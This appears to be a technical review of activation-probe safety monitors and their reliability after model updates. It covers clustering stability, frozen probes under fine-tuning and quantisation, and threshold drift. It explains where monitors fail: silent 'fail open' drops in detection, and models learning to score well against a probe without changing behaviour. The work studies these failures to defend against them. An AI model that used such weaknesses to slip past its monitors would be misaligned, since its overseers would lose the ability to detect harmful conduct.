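K-means starts from randomly chosen centroids. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Ward's method, which Goodfire used, starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger increases within-cluster variance the least.

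The result can change for three reasons:

- The tool seed. K-means usually stops at a local minimum that depends on its starting centroids. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes data with two well-separated groups and three centroids. With suitable random starts, k-means splits the first group about half the time and the second group otherwise. Ward's method has no random start, but its result still depends on the sample of inputs.
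- The number of clusters. The user normally has to choose it, and there is often no clear best value.
- The model. An update can move the activations relative to old centroids, or change which inputs lie close together.

### Comparing two clusterings

The numbers assigned to clusters are arbitrary, so comparing two clusterings requires checking which inputs each one groups together. The Rand index is the share of pairs of inputs on which two clusterings agree, either by putting both in the same cluster or by separating them. However, unrelated clusterings also agree on many pairs by chance.

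The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of inputs in cluster $i$ of the first clustering and cluster $j$ of the second, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the cluster sizes. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{I-E}{\frac12(A+B)-E}, \qquad E = \frac{AB}{\binom n2},$$

where $I=\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}2$ counts the pairs that share a cluster in both clusterings, $A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}2$ and $B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}2$ count those that do so in each one, and $E$ is the value of $I$ expected by chance. Identical clusterings score 1, random ones score 0 on average, and negative values are possible.

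Take the clusterings {1,2,3},{4,5,6} and {1,2},{3,4,5,6}. The first puts $A = 3+3 = 6$ pairs together and the second $B = 1+6 = 7$. They have $I = 4$ pairs in common: (1,2), (4,5), (4,6) and (5,6). There are 15 pairs in total, so $E = 6\times7/15 = 2.8$ and

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4-2.8}{6.5-2.8} \approx 0.32.$$

The plain Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. Only one input moved, so an ARI of 0.32 can reflect a fairly small change when there are few inputs.

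### Frozen centroids

The natural way to apply old clusters to a new model is to keep the centroids and assign each new activation to the nearest one. This can fail even if the activations keep the same positions relative to one another. Suppose four inputs have activations −1, 1, 3 and 5. K-means with two clusters puts the centroids at 0 and 4, with the boundary at 2. If an update then adds 1.5 to every activation, the second input moves from 1 to 2.5 and is assigned to the other cluster.

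| Old activation | Old cluster | New activation | Cluster with frozen centroids | Cluster after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | A | 0.5 | A | A |
| 1 | A | 2.5 | B | A |
| 3 | B | 4.5 | B | B |
| 5 | B | 6.5 | B | B |

The input that was at 1 is now at 2.5, closer to the centroid at 4 than to the one at 0, so it changes cluster even though the distances between inputs are the same. The ARI between the old clusters and the assignment to the frozen centroids is 0. Refitting moves the centroids to 1.5 and 5.5 and recovers the original groups, which gives an ARI of 1.

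Inputs near a cluster boundary are the most likely to change clusters when activations shift. If the four activations had been −0.2, 0.2, 3.8 and 4.2, the centroids would have been the same, but the shift of 1.5 would have changed no assignments. Before relying on frozen centroids, it makes sense to check how many inputs are almost as close to a second centroid as to their own.

Refitting produces new clusters that have no connection to the old descriptions, so someone has to match them to the old clusters by the inputs they share and then check the descriptions again.

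### Concept clusters before and after fine-tuning

In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues refitted clusters in this way for three older text encoders, BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used Ward's method to group word activations into 600 clusters per layer, before and after fine-tuning on tasks such as classifying film reviews by sentiment. They counted two clusters as matching if at least 95% of the words in one also appeared in the other.

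After fine-tuning for sentiment, many clusters in the lower layers still had a match in the original model, but almost none in the top layers did. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, had matching clusters only in its first two or three layers. In the top layers of the fine-tuned models, many clusters consisted of words from only positive or only negative sentences. The models relied on something these clusters reflected, since adding a single word from one of them to the start of a sentence often reversed the prediction.

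The overall pattern also held with 1,000 clusters, but the exact overlaps are hard to interpret. Only 52% of BERT's clusters had a match even in the embedding layer, which fine-tuning probably changed little, so much of the mismatch may come from the strict matching rule or from the clustering itself.

A baseline would help separate these causes. A team could cluster the old model several times, with different seeds and input samples, and compute the ARI between runs on the inputs they share. If two runs on the old model have an ARI of 0.6, an ARI of 0.55 between the old and new models is little evidence that the model has changed.

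### A stable clustering can still be wrong

Clusters that reappear in every run can still be wrong. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) prove that if only one clustering minimises the objective, an algorithm that finds the minimum will return nearly the same clustering from every large enough sample, even if the number of clusters is wrong.

For example, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters. K-means with five clusters still has a single best solution, which divides the range into five equal intervals, so a version of the algorithm that always found the best solution would return the same five groups every time.

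Instability can be just as misleading. Suppose half the points lie evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. With three clusters, the algorithm must split one of the two groups, and both choices are equally good, so the result varies between samples. If one group contains slightly more points, splitting that group becomes the single best solution and the clustering becomes stable, although three is the wrong number in both cases.

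The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the global minimum, which ordinary k-means often doesn't. Von Luxburg argues that this weakness can be useful, because runs from different random starts then tend to disagree when there are too many clusters, as in the example with two groups and three centroids. Large disagreement between runs is therefore a good reason not to build a monitor on a clustering. Even when runs agree, the team needs labelled inputs to check that the clusters correspond to something it wants to detect, and after an update it has to run those inputs through the new model as well.

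## Frozen probes after fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation

Standard quantisation rarely harms a frozen linear probe. Results for fine-tuning are mixed. Duan found that small LoRA updates noticeably worsened more than 40% of frozen probes, whereas Tsatsos found almost no loss after much heavier distillation. Much of the difference probably comes from what the probes detect and which tokens they read.

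### How a change in activations affects the score

Suppose an update moves a prompt's standardised activation from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The frozen probe's score becomes

$$s(x+\delta) = w\cdot(x+\delta)+b = s(x) + w\cdot\delta,$$

so the probe registers only the part of the movement that lies along $w$. A monitor's decision changes only if $w\cdot\delta$ carries the score across the threshold $T$. In the invented table of ten prompts, with a threshold of 1.0, "How can I kill a person?" scored 3.1. An update would have to lower that score by more than 2.1 before the monitor missed the prompt. "How do I break into someone's house?" scored 1.7, so a drop of just over 0.7 would be enough.

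AUROC depends on pairs of prompts. A harmful prompt $h$ falls below a benign prompt $g$ only if

$$w\cdot(\delta_g-\delta_h) > s(x_h)-s(x_g).$$

If an update moves every prompt by the same $\delta$, the left side is 0 and AUROC stays the same, but many scores may cross the threshold.

How far activations move is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and a length of 100, $w$ has length 1, and the mean scores of harmful and benign prompts differ by 5. If the old and new activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, each has moved by about 14. This would typically change the score by only about $14/\sqrt{4{,}096} \approx 0.2$ if the movement were in a random direction, but by 14, nearly three times the gap between the classes, if it were along $w$.

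So a cosine of 0.99 isn't high enough to be reassuring by itself. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also reports that SAE latents diverged significantly even though the cosine between old and new activations stayed very high. A tiny distance does limit how much a probe's score can change, because $|w\cdot\delta|$ can't exceed $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos compared four base models with versions trained only by reinforcement learning. The activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998, and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

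### A benchmark of twelve updates

Duan trained linear probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, for four monitoring tasks:

- Harmfulness: harmful versus harmless prompts from a public moderation dataset.
- Privacy: texts with personal information versus texts without it.
- Refusal-compliance: the unsafe prompts of XSTest versus its safe but alarming ones.
- High-stakes: synthetic prompts on the same topics with high or low stakes.

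Each probe read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at one of six layers, from 4 to 24. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, three of them available only for Qwen. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for general instruction following, refusal and removing personal information, and three were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on top of a 4-bit model. With five tool seeds, this gave 2,520 cells, each pairing one frozen probe with one updated model.

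| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Drops of at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
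| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Only 1.9% of the 840 quantisation cells had a drop of at least 0.05. Duan points out that developers design quantisation to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Rounding errors also presumably point in many directions, so they mostly cancel in $w\cdot\delta$, whereas training consistently pushes activations in directions that lower the loss. The result may not extend to cruder methods, since simple 4-bit rounding damaged more than half of the frozen SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B.

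Nearly the same cells failed whether the adapter was merged or kept separate, so the cause is the change in weights rather than how the operator serves the adapter. The 720 merged cells therefore add little independent evidence. The other cells are not fully independent either, because five probes trained on subsamples of the same prompts tend to fail together. The 43% rate comes from only two models and could easily be quite different in others, though the contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning appears in both.

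Training data may partly explain why Duan found QLoRA especially damaging compared with LoRA. The QLoRA adapter was trained only for safety, whereas the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training data. Harmfulness probes degraded mainly under safety training and held up well under privacy training. Comparing QLoRA with the safety LoRA alone would be fairer.

The monitored property matters about as much as the type of update:

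| Monitor | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Drops of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

These rates understate the risk from fine-tuning because a third of the cells test quantisation, which produced only 16 large drops in total. Depending on which monitors those 16 belong to, 82% to 86% of privacy probes had a large drop after fine-tuning, compared with 8% to 12% of refusal-compliance probes.

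It's unclear why privacy probes are so fragile. Duan suggests that personal information occupies low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily, and that two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model directly on such text. The second explanation can't fully account for the fragility, because in a smaller follow-up, privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates tested, including ones aimed at safety. Training a model on refusals also left the refusal-compliance probes mostly intact, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily damage the probes that monitor it.

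New probes fitted on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This is good evidence that the information usually survives, although it covers only 42 cells and the median does not show how much the worst ones recovered. Maps between the old and new activations also repaired the frozen probes without new labels.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Predicting which probes an update will break would save the work of testing them all. Duan trained models to predict the change in AUROC from information available beforehand, including the monitor, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original accuracy, and the separation between classes in the original activations. Duan compared these models with simple averages over similar cells, such as the mean change for the same monitor and layer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes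 when the predictor had to extrapolate.

| Held out from training | Best simple average | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The large gain for an unseen family is probably an overestimate. LoRA and merged LoRA count as separate families, so when one is held out, its near-duplicate remains in the training data. A learned predictor can use their shared features, but an average that needs a match on the update itself can't.

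Holding out a model is the most relevant test for a team with a new model, and in that test the learned predictor barely beats the averages. Most of its accuracy also comes from basic facts about the cell. In ordinary cross-validation, the predictor reaches a correlation of 0.669 using only the model, monitor, update and layer, and 0.703 after adding all the information about the probe and its activations.

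A rough ranking is still useful for deciding what to check first. Retesting 30% of the cells in the order the predictor ranked them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends the predictor only for setting priorities, because a low predicted risk can't replace a measurement.

### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos tested larger updates and found much smaller losses when applying frozen harmful-request probes from base models to their distilled and instruction-tuned successors. Every test used types of XSTest prompt that were absent from the probe's training data, and the layer that worked best on the base model's training prompts.

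To measure how far the representation had moved, Tsatsos also computed each model's safety direction, its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones. The angle below is between the base model's safety direction and its successor's.

| Base model and successor | Probe on the base model | Frozen probe on the successor | New probe on the successor | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
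| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruct | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
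| Qwen2.5-32B, instruct | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The frozen probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest. It changed by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic requests with benign ones that sound harmful. The angle didn't predict the change.

On XSTest, the frozen probes' AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of new probes. It still stayed level from the base models to their successors because the successors separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better, which roughly made up for the misalignment.

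A simple calculation explains why a rotation of 35 degrees costs so little. Let $d'$ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that the activations form two equal round clouds, and the direction between their centres turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe. The distance between the centres along the probe shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$, but the spread stays the same, so the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of $d'$. For the distilled Llama model, $\cos 35.1°$ is 0.82, which would lower the AUROC from the new probe's 0.930 to about 0.886. The frozen probe actually scored 0.897.

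In the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept between 0.88 and 0.98 of the separation, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's weight vector $w$ and so doesn't affect its output. This is plausible, since a logistic regression's $w$ usually differs from the safety direction. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from only four models with wide error margins, and probes on the instruction-tuned models did not consistently keep more separation than the angles predict.

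The rotation after distillation does not appear to be specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether the prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts.

A probe could also transfer well because it relies on the prompt's wording, which is the same for every model. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The base-model probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. Successful transfer therefore shows that the successor still represents whatever the probe detects, which may be partly how harmful a request sounds.

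### Why the two sets of results differ

The results agree fairly well on the data they share. Duan's refusal-compliance probes also use XSTest and were the most stable of the four, with a median change of −0.005. If Tsatsos had monitored privacy instead, the losses might have been much larger. But the choice of property doesn't explain everything, because Duan's harmfulness probes also failed fairly often.

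Layer choice probably explains little of the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results. Duan included early layers that a careful developer might avoid, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the base model. But Tsatsos also tested a simpler probe, the safety direction itself, at every layer of every network, and its average loss was never more than 0.030.

The size of the update doesn't seem to be the reason either, because fine-tuning on 800,000 samples is a much bigger change than training a small adapter. The content of the training may matter more. An adapter trained only on refusals or personal information changes how the model handles the inputs that some of these monitors run on, whereas the distilled models were trained mainly on long reasoning traces.

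Whether a probe has failed also depends on the definition of failure. Duan counts individual drops of 0.05, while Tsatsos averages over eight groups of prompts, which can hide failures in individual groups. With a fixed layer, the frozen probe on the distilled Llama model lost only 0.019 on average, but it lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy, both of which would count as large drops in Duan's benchmark.

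A fixed AUROC cutoff is also not equally strict for all monitors, because AUROC compresses differences near 1. Converting Duan's median figures to $d'$ gives a loss of roughly 12% for both the harmfulness and high-stakes probes, although their rates of large drops were 36% and 21% respectively. The loss is about 31% for privacy and 8% for refusal-compliance, so the most and least fragile monitors still differ.

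I find token position the most convincing remaining explanation. Tsatsos used raw prompts without a chat template and averaged over their last eight tokens, so the probes mostly read the request. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers.

 Running each set of probes at both positions would test this directly.

### Where in the prompt the probe reads

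*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the two positions within the same models. The main task was to tell whether a German text came from a person or an AI. For six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, Laubrock trained probes on the base and post-trained versions and tested each probe on the other version. Each version kept its own standardisation statistics, so the test measures whether the probe's direction still works and is not affected by shifts in the average activation.

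When the probes read the average activation over the text, changing the model lowered $d'$ by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. When they read the last token of the prompt, the drop grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. If a probe starts with a $d'$ of 2, a drop of 0.15 lowers its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90, while a drop of 1 lowers it to 0.76.

The evidence for text positions is weaker on two of the three collections of texts, where most probes already scored the maximum that the sample size allowed, which could hide moderate losses. The short chat messages are a better test because the probes' scores had room to fall, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

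A natural explanation for the difference is that information about a text reaches the answer through the tokens that follow it, and post-training changes how the model answers. Laubrock tested this by copying activations between versions of a model halfway through the network. In the Apertus model, the base version's answers separated human from AI texts with a $d'$ of 0.43, which fell to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model gave a $d'$ of −0.11, but copying those for the question and answer cue restored it to 0.41. In Apertus's lower layers, the text activations carried part of the change, so post-training doesn't only affect the later tokens.

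These experiments concern authorship, so applying them to harmfulness probes is an inference. They suggest that a monitor for harmful requests would degrade less after updates if it used activations from the request's tokens instead of the final template token. A monitor for the model's own conduct may not have that option. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan's probes on responses lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

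### Truth and refusal directions

Some properties seem to keep their direction through post-training better than others. Du, Li and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They computed a truth direction for each model by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, and these directions were very similar between the base and later versions. On six sets of statements, a probe from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B classified the later versions' activations about as accurately as their own probes did, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points.

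These probes also read the last token of the prompt, so reading from that position doesn't always cause problems. The prompts included four worked examples of true and false statements, which may have led the base and later models to prepare their answers in a similar way. The probes also read a layer chosen for how strongly it encoded truth, whereas Laubrock found the largest losses in the upper layers.

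The refusal direction, computed in the same way from harmful and harmless instructions, changed much more. The instruction-tuned Llama model normally refused 98% of harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed the model's own refusal direction from its activations, it refused 1%, compared with 95% when they removed the base model's direction instead.

Refusal directions transfer better from chat models to base models than the other way round. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests. They also found that chat models' refusal directions could induce or suppress refusals in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but transferred less well in LLaMA 1 7B. Post-training therefore seems to build on an existing refusal mechanism in some models and to change it more substantially in others.

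This is consistent with the stability of Duan's refusal-compliance probes. Those probes were first fitted to models that had already learned to refuse, and their labels describe whether the prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. The refusal experiments also test whether a direction controls behaviour. A direction can stop controlling behaviour and still separate harmful from harmless prompts, so these results are weak evidence about the accuracy of a frozen monitor.

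### Moved, erased or reclassified

A frozen probe can fail because the signal has moved to another direction, because the new model no longer represents it, or because the model now classifies the behaviour differently.

Refitting the probe helps distinguish the first two cases. In Duan's benchmark, refitted probes usually did well, which suggests that the signal had moved.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models lists that paired names with tasks, and trained probes to identify the task paired with a given name. During reinforcement learning on code, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered about half of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 0.792.

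A linear probe trained on limited data can miss information that is still there, so the remaining loss doesn't prove that the model erased anything. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison can't distinguish rotation from lost information, and another of their analyses found no detectable trend in refitted accuracy. Laubrock found that new probes at the last token did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one collection of texts. A property can therefore become harder to read at one position while remaining easy to read at another.

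A probe may score lower on a test after the model is updated even though it still works, because the update can change which labels are correct. Suppose a probe detects lies, defined as statements that the model believes to be false. If an update makes the model believe a false statement, repeating that statement no longer counts as a lie. The probe would be right to stop firing, but a test with the old labels would count this as a failure.

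Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) describe a possible example in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on invented documents to give it hidden behaviours, it also started treating unrelated fictional things as real. Its probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3% to 53%. Truth probes from the original model became much worse at separating real things from fictional ones, and their average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

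This fits a change in what the model believes, but the signal the probe reads may also have moved. A frozen probe's performance can stay nearly the same when the model's answers change. After the same kind of training, the gap between the probabilities Llama-3.3-70B gave to real things and to fictional things being real shrank from 86.5 to 50.3 percentage points, yet the frozen probes' AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

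The remedy depends on what the labels describe. Whether a request asks for help with a burglary doesn't depend on the model, so the team can refit the probe with the old labels. Labels for lying or intent describe the model itself, so the team has to check them against the new model's beliefs and behaviour before refitting. Once developers use a probe's score as a training target, the probe is no longer independent evidence, because the model can learn to get a good score without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this with frozen probes.

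## Alarm thresholds after a model update

After an update, a probe can rank harmful prompts above benign ones almost as well as before but raise many times more false alarms, or miss half of the harmful prompts it used to catch. Running stored benign prompts through the new model reveals most of these problems, while checks based on AUROC miss nearly all of them because AUROC measures only ranking.

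### Why ranking can survive when the alarm fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update turns every score $s$ into $ks+c$, with $k$ positive, AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold $T$ can change a lot.

Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution and harmful scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. AUROC is 0.983 in every row below.

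| Change to all scores | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 75% |
| shift of +1 | 9.2% | 95% |
| shift of +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% |
| spread multiplied by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% |
| spread multiplied by 1.2, then shift of +0.5 | 6.4% | 93% |
| shift of −1 | 0.04% | 37% |

For the fifth row, the threshold is now $(2.33-0.5)/1.2 = 1.525$ standard deviations above the benign mean, and 6.4% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The last row is the most dangerous for a safety monitor because detection halves, but the operator sees only fewer alarms, which might look like an improvement.

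The same shift multiplies the false-positive rate more when the threshold is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a rate of 0.1% by 18, a rate of 1% by 9 and a rate of 5% by 5. The absolute increase is largest at the loosest of these thresholds, where the monitor goes from flagging 5% of benign traffic to 26%.

### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens with real releases. They trained harmful-request probes on one public checkpoint, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to a later checkpoint. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 update-dataset cells. The prompts came from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public collections of harmful and benign requests. In each cell, they averaged the results over 1,000 splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold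 and another for testing it.

In the study, a cell "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. In the first phase, 8 of 9 cells failed closed. In the second, 2 of 9 failed closed and 1 failed open. The table shows 7 of the 18 cells.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
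| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning | 1.05 | 0.829 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
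| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise was in the first row, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 splits, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages. In the normal example, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would produce the same rise. No cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes is stale under Duan's AUROC criteria.

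In all ten cells that failed closed, the monitor caught more harmful prompts, as it would with a lower threshold. It also raised more false alarms, especially on harmless requests that sound alarming. At layer 16 of Mistral-7B, the probe went from flagging 5.3% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts to flagging 48.0%. Tsatsos saw a similar rise after distillation. Probes with a default threshold of 0 flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled successors. That threshold wasn't set to meet a target rate, so only the increase is relevant here.

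Only one cell failed open, so we can't estimate how common such failures are, but that cell closely resembles the last row of the normal example. Detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUROC fell by only 0.004.

Neither the type of GPU nor the use of a linear probe accounts for these results. Running the same Mistral weights on a different type of GPU changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3% of its value. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, 7 of the 9 first-phase cells still failed closed.

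### Why the two phases can't be compared

It would be tempting to conclude that turning a base model into a chat model breaks thresholds and that later updates are mostly safe. The design doesn't support this, because several things changed between the phases at once:

- All the first-phase updates start from base models, and six of the seven lead to instruct models. The second phase consists mainly of updates to models that were already instruction-tuned.
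- The first phase fed every model the raw prompt and averaged activations over all its tokens. The second used each instruct model's chat template and averaged over the tokens of the user's message.
- Most first-phase cells use Aegis 2.0, while all second-phase cells use WildGuardMix.
- Shire and Kim fixed a rule for choosing the second-phase updates before they had any evaluation scores. They had no such written rule in the first phase.

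The prompt format matters even within the second phase. In three second-phase cells, the text around the user's message changed along with the weights, and these include both cells that failed closed. Llama 3.1, for instance, adds a default system message that Llama 3 didn't have. When the researchers read the last token of the templated prompt instead, no second-phase cell failed closed, and two of those three failed open. They also selected a new layer for this version, so it doesn't isolate the effect of token position, but it shows that the direction of the failure can depend on how the probe reads the prompt.

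There is still some evidence that late post-training steps move the threshold less. Over four such steps in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, the false-positive rate after the update was between 0.78 and 1.06 times the rate before. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous submission from October 2026, *The base case*, which followed probes through the post-training of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. By their account, it also found that rankings held up while the threshold drifted, and that updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to the base model.

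### Two numbers explain most of the change

If scores mostly shift and stretch, the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores should be enough to explain the new false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested this with what they call a two-moment model. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same after it. The model moves each old score $s$ to

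$$\tilde s = \mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counts how many of the moved scores reach $T$. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, because it keeps the shape of the old scores.

The researchers registered their predictions for the second phase before seeing its scores. Over 63 combinations of update and layer, the model's estimate of the change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5%, compared with 73.0% for a version that used only the shift. Many of these combinations were easy to get right because they hardly changed. Among the 22 that did change, the full model was within that factor in 17 and the shift-only version in 9. So the spread matters, as in the normal example, but in the other five the upper tail changed in some other way. The model also takes $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ from the prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates, so it can be used to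 explain a change that has already happened but not to forecast one.

A smaller experiment suggests that safety training pushes the benign scores upwards. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on either Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF.

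At the layer that the probe reads, the average benign activation moved 29 units after training on Alpaca and 51 after training on the safety data, where a unit is one standard deviation of a coordinate. The cosine between this movement and the probe's direction was −0.001 for Alpaca and 0.041 for the safety data. Multiplying length by cosine gives movements along the probe's direction of about −0.04 and 2.1. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.041 is larger than nearly all random directions would give, and with the safety data the activations moved far enough that many benign prompts crossed the threshold. Safety training may make the model represent ordinary requests as more suspicious, which the probe then detects, but with one training run per dataset the evidence is only suggestive.

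### A check on stored benign prompts

A team that kept the benign prompts it used to set the threshold can run them through the updated model. Nobody has to label anything new. Shire and Kim turn the resulting scores into an estimate of how much the false-positive rate has changed,

$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. In the example with a shift of 0.5 and a spread of 1.2, $G$ is about 6.4. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Unlike the two-moment model, it assumes normal tails, and its prompts are separate from those that measure the real change.

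They tried it on 156 layer cells, which are the nine first-phase cells read at a range of layers instead of one. On average, about 103 of these were damaged, meaning the false-positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two in either direction.

| Check | Share of damaged cells it flags | Share of undamaged cells it clears |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or is now below 0.70 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
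| Estimated rate, $G$ | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.966 | 0.543 |

The AUROC rule flags two cells. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test tests for any change in the distribution of benign scores, so it also reacts to changes that don't reach the threshold. Counting how many stored prompts now set off the alarm works about as well as $G$ and needs no assumption about the tails, so there is little reason to prefer the formula. Layers of the same model tend to fail together, so the 156 cells amount to far fewer independent tests, but the gap between 0.019 and 0.9 is too large for this to matter.

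High representation similarity doesn't guarantee that an alarm threshold will still work after a model update. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, linear CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has moved, the team can choose a new threshold without changing the probe, by applying the original 1% rule to the stored prompts' new scores. In the nine first-phase cells, this brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

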